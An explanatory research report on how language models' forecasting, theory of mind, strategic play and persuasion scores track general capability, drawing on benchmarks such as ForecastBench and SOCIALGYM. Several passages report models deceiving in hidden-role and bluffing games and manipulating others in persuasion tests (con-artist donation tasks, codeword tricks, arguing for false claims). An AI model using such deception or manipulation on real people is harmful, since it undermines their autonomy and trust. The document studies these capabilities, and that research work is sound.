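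Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the human baseline. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores from 2024 stay fixed. The newer systems never answered the same questions as those people, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty and link them through models in between. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, the company adds that its smallest projects use at least 16 superforecasters per question, compared with about eight in the 2024 exercise. These objections are fair, though the company has an interest in the answer. The institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and in July it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

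Results from Metaculus also fit the trend less well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum summary, puts the gap between bots and professional forecasters in the site's own tests at 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but the results show no sign that it shrank as models improved.

### How much of the gain comes from the model itself?

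The institute keeps a baseline leaderboard for language models with no tools or extra training, and a tournament leaderboard that allows anything. The July result comes from the tournament leaderboard. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Some other entrants also use models they trained themselves.

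Another advantage on the tournament board is that the institute puts a recent market price in the prompt for each market question, and a model can simply repeat that price. GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices.

Dominus (2026), a forum writer, calculated in *The Copier Line* how much seeing the market price raises a model's score. The calculation uses the Brier Index, which the institute adopted in March 2026 and defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier), so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The institute runs its own models twice on the same market questions, and they typically score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged as the forecast would score 70.9. By comparison, Kučinskas and colleagues report that a year of progress in the best models raised the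 overall index by 2.4 points.

The superforecasters, who also saw the market price, scored 75.6 on market questions, while Cassi scored 76.6. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were clearly worse than the price and none was clearly better. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a company preprint, likewise found that models add almost nothing to the price and that their contribution does not rise with scale.

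The best models of 2024 were also all given the market price, so part of the original correlation may come from how sensibly a model uses a good forecast already in its prompt. This can't explain the whole correlation, because models' scores on market questions also improved by 0.036 a year on the baseline board, where they see no prices.

A developer might be able to improve forecasting alone, because search, market prices and averaging several models' answers all make forecasts better without changing the underlying models. These methods give no reason to expect the models to become more persuasive.

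Without search or market prices, newer models don't always forecast better. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions under these conditions. On the more recent half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.216 for always giving the overall share of questions that resolved "yes". The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, even though the newer models had the advantage of training data that ran past the start of the test period. Only the weaker Qwen models improved with size, from 0.234 with 7 billion parameters to 0.210 with 32 billion.

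This is weaker evidence against the correlation than it seems. On the 2024 trend line, a model 30 Arena points ahead of another should score only about 0.009 better, roughly the smallest difference Li and colleagues could detect. Capability can therefore predict forecasting accuracy across several generations of models even if it is little help in telling which of two recent models forecasts better.

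### Accuracy and calibration

A Brier score reflects both calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones.

Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 90% for fifty of the events, of which 40 happen, and 10% for the rest, of which 10 happen. This forecaster is overconfident throughout, because the true frequencies are 80% and 20%, but scores 0.17. The Brier score splits into two averages over the questions:

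$$\text{Brier} = \overline{(q-p)^2} + \overline{q(1-q)}$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability and $q$ is how often events with that stated probability happen. The first term measures miscalibration. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.01 for the second, so perfect calibration would improve the second forecaster's score by only 0.01. The other term is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.16 for the second.

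In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues measured Brier scores and calibration error from models' confidence in their answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Among chat models, the correlation with accuracy on the test was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.201 for calibration error, where a positive correlation means that more accurate models did better on the measure. They count correlations below 0.40 as low. They conclude that the Brier score is misleading for comparing calibration across models because it mostly reflects accuracy. Calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which suggests that it depends partly on training after the initial stage.

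Those results, however, come from exam questions, which don't require predicting the future. Results from tests on real events only partly match them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from the betting market Kalshi and found that models with similar accuracy differed threefold in calibration error, and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

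Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, ran a larger test called Prophet Arena, with 1,367 events from Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport. Every model received the same news and the same market prices. These are the results for five of the 23 models and for the market price itself, with lower figures better in both columns:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
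|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

The market price comes second on the Brier score and last on calibration. Llama 4 Scout has by far the worst Brier score but is slightly better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Still, across all 23 models, the strong ones typically had calibration errors of 0.05 or less, and the weaker ones had errors between 0.06 and 0.2.

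Yang and colleagues also had a language model grade the reasoning behind the forecasts. The five models got fairly similar grades for choosing sources, but for combining evidence GPT-5 got 4.14 out of 5 and Llama 4 Scout got 2.29. If skill at combining evidence separates good forecasters from bad ones, forecasting accuracy should follow general capability. The pattern is far from perfect, though, since Claude Sonnet 4 got a lower grade for combining evidence than Gemini 2.5 Flash but had a slightly better Brier score.

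### Forecasts of quantities

The evidence so far concerns yes-or-no questions, but a health ministry may need to know how many people will fall ill and how bad it could get. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models do worse on some questions of this kind.

The main test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow and fight. Models read a report on a game between computer players and predicted quantities such as a civilisation's treasury. For each quantity they gave five percentiles, from the 10th (the value they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below) to the 90th. The scoring rule amounts to adding up the Brier scores at every possible threshold, so it penalises a forecast that is far too high much more than one that is slightly too high.

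When models forecast a game, the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 (interval −0.72 to −0.02) for forecasts 210 turns ahead. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, more capable models still did better, with a correlation of 0.45.

The trouble comes from growth that speeds up and then suddenly ends. More capable models are better at spotting such a trend and raise their high-end estimates to follow it. When a war or a collapse ends the growth, those estimates are far too high. Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation on simulated data. The correlation was −0.62 for epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention stopped them, and 0.61 for series that grew in a straight line and then crashed.

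The same reversal appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices, hyperinflation and measles. The measles result is the most persuasive, because the researchers used every usable season from 1928 to 1962 instead of picking ones that ended in a sharp fall. The reversal did not appear for influenza, whose outbreaks overshoot less.

Telling the models what the data represented helped in some cases. When given the country and start date, more capable models again forecast COVID-19 better than less capable ones. This made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crises when asked. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

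ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions when Merrill and colleagues published this, so its correlations with capability could not have shown the problem. As of July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges of values that autumn.

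## How closely do theory of mind, strategic play and persuasion follow general capability?

The evidence on social skill comes from many smaller tests rather than a benchmark like ForecastBench, which regularly adds new questions and covers many models. The results differ by skill. Models generally get better at inferring beliefs as they become more capable. Strategic play follows general capability in only some games. Persuasion results depend on whether the model argues honestly or manipulates, and on whether it refuses the task.

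### Strategic play

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, had ten language models play 22 games against one another. The rules decide every outcome, so nobody has to judge how socially skilled a model seems. The games belong to five families:

- Normal-form games, such as rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose moves at the same time and usually without talking.
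- Economic games, in which they divide or trade resources.
- Bluffing games, in which they can lie about hidden cards, dice or goods.
- Hidden-role games, in which secret teams try to identify or fool each other. In Werewolves, for example, villagers discuss who the werewolves might be and then vote someone out.
- Social strategy games, in which players form alliances and vote each other out, as on the television show *Survivor*.

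He and colleagues turned the results of the 18 competitive games into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

GPT-5-mini has the highest overall rating, 1122, and Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest, 922. GPT-5-mini should therefore beat it about 76% of the time.

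The researchers then compared the models' order on these ratings with their order on other benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning. ToMBench and FANToM are theory-of-mind tests, in which a model has to pick out what the people in a story or dialogue know or believe. These are the rank correlations:

| Games | MMLU-Pro | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
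| Hidden-role | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Normal-form | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Economic | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

Skill at hidden-role games correlates with general knowledge about as strongly as ordinary benchmarks correlate with each other. As villagers in Werewolves, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast about three quarters of their votes for a werewolf, compared with about 40% for random voting. The four smallest models did no better than chance.

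Most of the difference between models in Werewolves comes from what they tell each other. When He and colleagues removed the discussion phase, the models ranked in nearly the same order, but the spread of their ratings shrank from 725 points to 232. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30% of their games instead of 96%. Replacing the discussion with a private turn for each model to reason did not help.

A model that is good at spotting liars isn't necessarily good at lying. In Undercover, most players have the same secret word and a minority have a similar one. Ratings for the majority, who have to find the odd ones out, range from 815 to 1521, while ratings for the minority, who have to blend in, range only from 781 to 995. But this pattern doesn't hold in every game. GPT-5-mini wins 89% of its games as a werewolf against the other models.

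Hidden-role play correlates slightly more with ToMBench than with MMLU-Pro, but those two tests also correlate with each other, at 0.83 in the published scores for the ten models. A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that a third measure explains. Hidden-role play still correlates with ToMBench at 0.71 after controlling for MMLU-Pro, while its correlation with MMLU-Pro falls to 0.24 after controlling for ToMBench. This is some evidence of a social ability beyond general knowledge, but the 95% interval for the 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

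Ten models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. The true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.95 where the measured value is 0.81, and from about −0.65 to 0.6 where it is −0.05. Seven of the models are small, with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and even GPT-5-mini is well behind the leading models of 2026. The wide range of ability in the sample probably also raises the correlations, because a model that can barely follow a conversation will do badly at almost everything.

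### Why the economic games look different

The economic correlation of −0.05 seems to show a social skill that has nothing to do with general capability. The formula for a rank correlation helps to show how much weight it can bear:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's positions on the two lists. For hidden-role play and MMLU-Pro, the squared differences add up to 32, which gives a correlation of 0.81. For economic play and MMLU-Pro, they add up to 174, which gives −0.05. Qwen3-1.7B contributes 64 of the 174 because it is last on MMLU-Pro but second in the economic games. Without this model, the correlation would be 0.15.

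That second place means little, because only two of the economic games are competitive and their results reliably separate only GPT-5-mini from the other models. He and colleagues ranked the models on random halves of the economic games and estimated a reliability of 0.68, where 1 would mean that chance plays no part. This noise can't fully explain why the economic games' ranking has a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall one. If the games measured the same skill as the whole tournament, the correlation should still be about 0.82.

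Part of the explanation may be what the models were trying to achieve. In Bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and whoever has more tokens at the end wins. A model that accepts an offer of four tokens gains four but falls two behind, and if it refuses, neither player gets any. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. GPT-5-mini's choices would make sense for a player who wanted to collect tokens rather than finish with more than its opponent.

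Weak play can also raise a model's score by accident. In Insider, a hidden-role game, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them, the Insider, already knows. The others then try to work out who the Insider is. Qwen3-1.7B's teams ask such poor questions that the Insider usually has to supply the word, which gives the Insider away. They catch the Insider in 76% of the games in which someone finds the word. GPT-5-mini's teams find the word together and catch the Insider in 26% of such games.

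Normal-form games are the closest of the five families to pure opponent modelling, but some leave little room for skill. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can beat a player who chooses at random. The typical model is only 10 points above a random player in normal-form games, compared with 205 in hidden-role games. Performance in bluffing games also follows general capability loosely. The published ratings correlate at 0.24 with MMLU-Pro scores, and Gemma3-4B ranks third while the much larger Gemma3-27B ranks last.

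These low correlations are therefore weak evidence that opponent modelling is independent of general capability. They are better evidence that winning a strategic game often depends on other things, such as whether a model prioritises its own payoff or finishing ahead.

### Keeping secrets

In Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word, and each gives a clue that shows they know it without revealing it. In Spyfall, everyone but the spy knows a location. He et al. measured how often each model kept the word out of its clues and the location out of public discussion.

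Secret keeping correlated with FANToM at 0.85 in Chameleon and 0.91 in Spyfall. It correlated with PrivacyLens, a test of whether a model recognises when it shouldn't share private information, at 0.76 and 0.65. Its correlations with MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were only 0.34 to 0.51. Secret keeping looks like a social skill that depends more on understanding what others know than on general knowledge.

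One family of models may explain much of the pattern, though. The four lowest FANToM scores are all from Qwen models, including Qwen3-32B, which is third on MMLU-Pro. All four Qwen models also gave away the location in at least 19% of their Spyfall games. He et al. ran the Qwen3 models without step-by-step reasoning, which may have worsened their results on both measures. With only ten models, it is hard to tell whether the two skills are linked or one company's models share a weakness.

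The Chameleon measure also misses many leaks. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never used the secret word as a clue, but they named it in the later discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively, usually while explaining why they suspected someone.

### Inferring what others believe

Theory-of-mind tests have larger samples. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) on 192 short passages that work like the Sally-Anne test. For example, someone moves an object from a box to a basket while its owner is either watching or away. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "box" and "basket".

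Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56%, barely better than guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

Size was the best predictor of accuracy. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. Parameter count, the amount of training text and whether the model was trained to follow instructions together explained 44% of the variance in accuracy, but only parameter count was statistically significant. The relationship between size and accuracy was far from perfect. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 did better than the 32-billion-parameter version.

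The number of parameters is a crude measure of capability, because a large model with little training can still be weak. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) separated the effects of size and training by testing saved copies of models from different points in training. They compared the OLMo 2 models with the Pythia models, which come in similar sizes but were trained on about a tenth as much text or less. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, although it was trained on far more text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in training.

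Rivière and colleagues also asked simpler questions about the same stories, such as where the object ended up and who moved it. Models generally learned to answer these first and remained better at them. This fits the idea that tracking beliefs builds on ordinary reading comprehension. If so, belief tracking could hardly improve without some rise in general ability.

Some of the improvement on false beliefs may have come from a bias toward predicting them. The 13-billion-parameter model was more likely to predict a false belief when the final sentence contained the word "thinks", even if the character had watched the object move. Its accuracy on those passages fell suddenly late in training.

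### Knowing what you don't know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tested how 28 models use information about beliefs. The model plays a character in a room where people come and go and objects move between containers. At the end, the model, its teammate or an opponent must name what is in one container, and a right answer earns a point. Before that, the model can give up half a point to ask or tell someone what the container holds, or it can pass without losing anything. It should tell its teammate if the teammate missed the last change, and ask if it was out of the room itself.

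When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on every task. Newer models reached human level at judging what others knew, but none did clearly better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. Models that scored higher on one task about other people generally scored higher on the others, but self-knowledge scores correlated with none of them.

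The missing correlation is partly an effect of guessing, although it seems to show that two kinds of theory of mind are separate. If every model is guessing on a task, the differences between their scores are mostly luck and won't correlate with scores on other tasks. When models could reason first, the best did almost perfectly on every task, and self-knowledge improved with general capability and no longer stood out much from the other skills. The result therefore shows that one skill appeared later than another more clearly than it shows that the two are independent.

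### Broad tests of social intelligence

Two other recent benchmarks are meant to cover social skill as a whole. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write the next turn of a role-played conversation, together with the character's thoughts about everyone's state of mind. Trained annotators compared the responses in pairs and cast 17,676 votes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities". They support this with two pairs of models that score similarly on technical benchmarks but very differently on theirs. They do not report how scores on their benchmark correlate with those on any general benchmark. GPT-5.1 leads their ranking and three smaller models are at the bottom, as one would expect if social skill followed general capability. Two exceptions among the 105 possible pairs are compatible with a strong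 correlation.

Their results do show that models' social strengths vary by situation. The ranking of models was stable within a category such as romance or conflict, but often differed between categories. A single correlation with general capability would hide these differences.

In the other benchmark, from *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models rank three responses to a social situation from best to worst. Five leading models got between 71% and 79% of the 137 rankings right, compared with 70% for a group of 14 people. With only five models, even a rank correlation as strong as 0.9, positive or negative, would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so these scores can't show whether social skill tracks general capability.

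### Persuasion and model size

For a while, the best evidence suggested that making models bigger would soon stop making them more persuasive. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 short messages written by 24 models about ten American political issues. It randomly assigned 25,982 people to read one of these messages, one written by a person, or nothing, then compared the groups' opinions. On average, a message from a medium-sized model moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

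Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count, or 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. Going from 70 to 700 billion parameters would therefore add only as much as going from 7 to 70 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B.

Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why larger models were more persuasive. They scored each message on length, readability, emotional and moral language, and task completion, meaning whether the message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion. Once they adjusted for it, model size no longer had a significant effect. The two strongest models already had perfect task completion scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from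 size. The study later appeared in *PNAS* as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

This suggests that basic competence mattered a great deal for short messages and that anything beyond it mattered little. It doesn't make persuasion independent of general capability, because writing coherently and following instructions are general abilities, and adjusting for them removes part of what capability contributes.

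In another early study, however, Anthropic found that each of three generations of its Claude models was more persuasive than the last, among both small and large models. Generations differ in much more than size, including in the later training that shapes how a model writes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* found that this later training and the choice of prompt raised persuasion more than scale did in conversations about politics.

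### Persuasion by recent models

Recent models are much more persuasive than people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The AI systems moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

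The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers later coached the debaters and held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over them disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). If persuasion depends on producing many relevant facts quickly, general knowledge should help, and a model may not need to understand the person it is talking to especially well.

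In experiments with seven leading models and 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models had, on average, more than twice the estimated effect of real campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so leading models have not all reached the same ceiling in persuasion. However, a ranking of seven models is weak evidence of how closely persuasion follows general capability.

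More capable models usually do better in tests where models persuade other models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the opinions of a small Llama model more than smaller ones did. *SOCIALGYM* labels five of its games as tests of persuasion, and the published ratings on those games have a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU-Pro. Three of the five are hidden-role games, however, so the figure partly repeats the earlier one. A language model may also be persuaded by arguments that wouldn't persuade a person.

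### Honest argument and manipulation

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) make the most direct comparison of persuasion with general capability in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some tests involve honest argument, such as persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, while others involve manipulation, such as playing a con artist who talks another model into donating money.

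The persuasion tests ranked the models very differently. Among the eight tests with reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25, and random error in the scores is unlikely to explain a figure this low. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Most of the tests of honest persuasion followed general capability, but two of the three reliable tests of manipulation did not. This pattern comes from only eight tests, and with 15 models a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.27, so a true correlation of zero could easily be measured as 0.4.

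More capable models may be better at manipulating than their scores suggest. They often refused the manipulative tasks, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter, so they explain only part of the disagreement.

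## What do these figures say about forecasting and social skill together?

These figures provide very little evidence about how forecasting and social skill are related, because the forecasting figures and the social figures come from different models. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the same language models on both skills and reported how the scores correlate. Anyone who wants an estimate has to infer it from how closely each skill follows general capability.

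### What exists instead

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and released the scores. None of the benchmarks is meant to test forecasting or social skill. The capability benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarising, and the rest cover safety topics such as bias and refusing harmful requests. The researchers left out all multi-turn benchmarks, which excludes most tests of persuasion and strategic play.

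*SocietyBench* (2026) is closer to this subject. It disguises real social events as events in an invented world, so that models can't simply remember what happened, and then scores the models' predictions of what comes next. But a model could do well either because it understands people or because it handles probabilities well, and the benchmark doesn't measure these abilities separately.

Another option is to join public score tables by model name. Lee and colleagues did this to compare forecasting with general capability, and Epoch AI lets anyone download its collection of benchmark scores. But social scores for the same models are hard to find. Only two of *SOCIALGYM*'s ten models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, are among the 30 ForecastBench models that Lee and colleagues matched. The fifteen models in Dementaviciute and colleagues' persuasion tests include only one of the 30, Llama 3.3 70B.

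The best match is *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), in which 49 models played 999 games modelled on *Survivor*. In each game, seven players talk in private, make pitches and vote each other out, and the eliminated players choose the winner. At least 11 of the 49 models are also on Lee and colleagues' list. That is too few to be much use, because a correlation of 0.54 among 11 models would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The ratings also reflect more than persuasion, since voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own developer.

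### The limits on the unmeasured correlation

Suppose forecasting has a correlation of $a$ with general capability, and social skill has a correlation of $b$. Their correlation with each other, $r$, then has to lie within these limits:

$$r = ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The product $ab$ is the correlation that general capability would produce if nothing else linked the two skills. The square root is the most that other factors could add to or subtract from that correlation.

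The correlation is 0.68 for forecasting, from ForecastBench, and *SOCIALGYM* found about 0.80 for social skill in its competitive games. The correlation between forecasting and social skill could therefore be anything from about 0.10 to 0.98, which is the product of the two figures (0.54) plus or minus the square root of (1 − 0.46) × (1 − 0.64), or 0.44.

The extremes are unrealistic. A correlation of 0.10 would require every model that forecasts better than its capability predicts to do worse on social tasks than its capability predicts, by an exactly proportional amount. But even if other influences had half their maximum effect, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.76.

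These inputs are only illustrative, because the formula strictly holds only if all the correlations come from the same models and the same measure of capability. The 0.68 comes from 23 models, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the 0.80 comes from ten mostly small models, with capability measured by MMLU-Pro.

The limits also depend heavily on the social test. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), where models bargained as buyers and sellers, negotiating skill had a correlation of 0.93 with MMLU. Two of Dementaviciute and colleagues' tests gave much lower figures. In one, a model has to trick another into saying a codeword, and in the other it has to argue for false claims. Keeping 0.68 for forecasting gives these results:

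| Social test | Correlation with capability | Implied correlation with forecasting if nothing else links them | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| *SOCIALGYM*, competitive games | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| Codeword trick | 0.58 | 0.39 | −0.20 to 0.99 |
| *SOCIALGYM*, economic games | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.77 to 0.70 |
| Arguing for false claims | −0.57 | −0.39 | −0.99 to 0.21 |

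Even with the negotiation figure, the possible values for the correlation between forecasting and social skill span more than 0.5. Both skills would need a correlation of about 0.95 with general capability to narrow that range to 0.2.

### Removing general capability

The figure that would help most is the partial correlation between forecasting and social skill, with general capability removed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, describe how to calculate one from rankings. Rank the models on forecasting, social skill and general capability. Fit a line that predicts forecasting rank from capability rank, and note how far each model is above or below it. Do the same for social skill. The partial correlation is the correlation between these two sets of gaps. With ordinary correlations, there is a shortcut:

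$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

With the inputs of 0.68 and 0.80, a measured correlation of 0.54 gives a partial correlation of 0. A measured correlation of 0.68 gives 0.3, and 0.80 gives 0.58. So a study could find a correlation of 0.54 between forecasting and social skill and still have no evidence of a link beyond general capability.

Adjusting for capability can greatly change the correlation between two persuasion tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between persuading a model to accept an opinion and persuading a simulated person to eat less meat. These tests have correlations of 0.90 and 0.63 with capability, so if capability were their only link, they would have a correlation of about 0.57 (0.90 × 0.63) with each other. After the adjustment, almost no correlation remains (−0.01). The adjustment can also reveal a link. Arguing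 for false claims has a correlation of −0.11 with the meat test, but a partial correlation of 0.39. More capable models do better on the meat test and worse at arguing for false claims, which masks the positive correlation between the two tests.

The adjustment removes only as much general capability as the chosen measure captures. Suppose 80% of the variance in that measure reflects general capability and the rest is noise. If general capability were the only link between forecasting and social skill, the two would correlate at 0.54 ÷ 0.8 = 0.68, and the formula would still give a partial correlation of about 0.3.

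### Unreliable tests

Noise in the forecasting and social tests themselves usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. To estimate a test's reliability, researchers can split its questions into random halves, correlate the models' scores on the two halves, and adjust for each half being shorter than the full test. A method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 then corrects the correlation between two tests:

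$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{R_F R_S}}$$

$R_F$ and $R_S$ are the reliabilities of the forecasting and social tests. If they were 0.7 and 0.8, correcting for unreliability would raise a measured correlation of 0.54 to 0.72. The same correction raised the average agreement among Dementaviciute and colleagues' eight reliable persuasion tests only from 0.25 to 0.29.

The correction can't fix a test whose results depend on arbitrary choices. In the ninth persuasion test, models argue for a wrong answer in a debate. When the researchers removed a limit on message length, the new ranking of models correlated at only 0.21 with the old one.

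Forecasting tests, too, can correlate only moderately with each other. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the strategy game Freeciv with their accuracy on ForecastBench's questions from real-world data. The correlation was 0.43 overall and 0.63 for the nearest events in the game. A correlation of 0.5 between a forecasting test and a social test would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing how strongly two forecasting tests correlate across the same models.

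### Too few models

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of the models that could exist. To get a rough 95% interval for a correlation, first convert it to a scale on which the error is about the same size everywhere:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On the new scale, the interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ either side of the converted correlation, where $n$ is the number of models. *SOCIALGYM*'s correlation of 0.79 converts to 1.07. With ten models the margin is 0.74, so the interval runs from 0.33 to 1.81, which converts back to correlations of 0.32 and 0.95. If the true correlation for social skill were 0.32, social skill's correlation with forecasting could be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.91.

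Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in their own data. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The same scale shows how many models a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about

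$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{z}\right)^2 + 4$$

To reliably detect a partial correlation of 0.3, which has a $z$ of 0.31, the study needs roughly 85 independent models. With 30 models, it could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.5 or more, and with eleven, about 0.8 or more. Epoch AI's index covers 264 models, but versions of the same model don't count as independent observations.

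### The missing study

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tests whether a model's theory of mind score predicts its score on understanding what speakers imply better than general language ability does. The missing study would use the same design for forecasting and social skill.

In a controlled study, every model would answer live forecasting questions with the same news and no market prices to copy, and would keep the same settings on every test. Joining existing score tables can't guarantee consistent settings, because Epoch AI's index takes each model's highest score on each benchmark, whatever the reasoning effort. The index would still be a good measure of general capability, because its 59 benchmarks include neither ForecastBench nor the social tests discussed here. If they did, controlling for general capability would also remove some of the link between forecasting and social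 skill.

The study would need several social tests, because a model can be good at one social task and poor at another. *AREG* (Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim) had models try to extract money from each other in conversation, and found a correlation of only 0.33 between how well they extracted money and how well they resisted.

*Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) offers a good candidate test for theory of mind. In it, a simulated character has a hidden motive, such as a colleague who seems helpful but is undermining the user. A simulated user describes the events, and the model has to name the motive. The majority view among ten people was right in 88% of cases, while none of the 12 models scored above 81% from the user's first message.

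Persuasion is harder to measure at this scale. The earlier experiments on seven leading models used 19,145 people, and testing 85 models at that rate would require more than 230,000. A full study would probably have to test most models on simulated listeners and check a few on real people.

A prediction test could put social skill on the same scale as forecasting. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) proposes an experiment in which a system gives the probability that a person will accept an offer in a negotiation, and researchers grade it with the Brier score. Relying on this test alone would be risky, because two tests that both use Brier scores might correlate because some models are better calibrated. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted correlations about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

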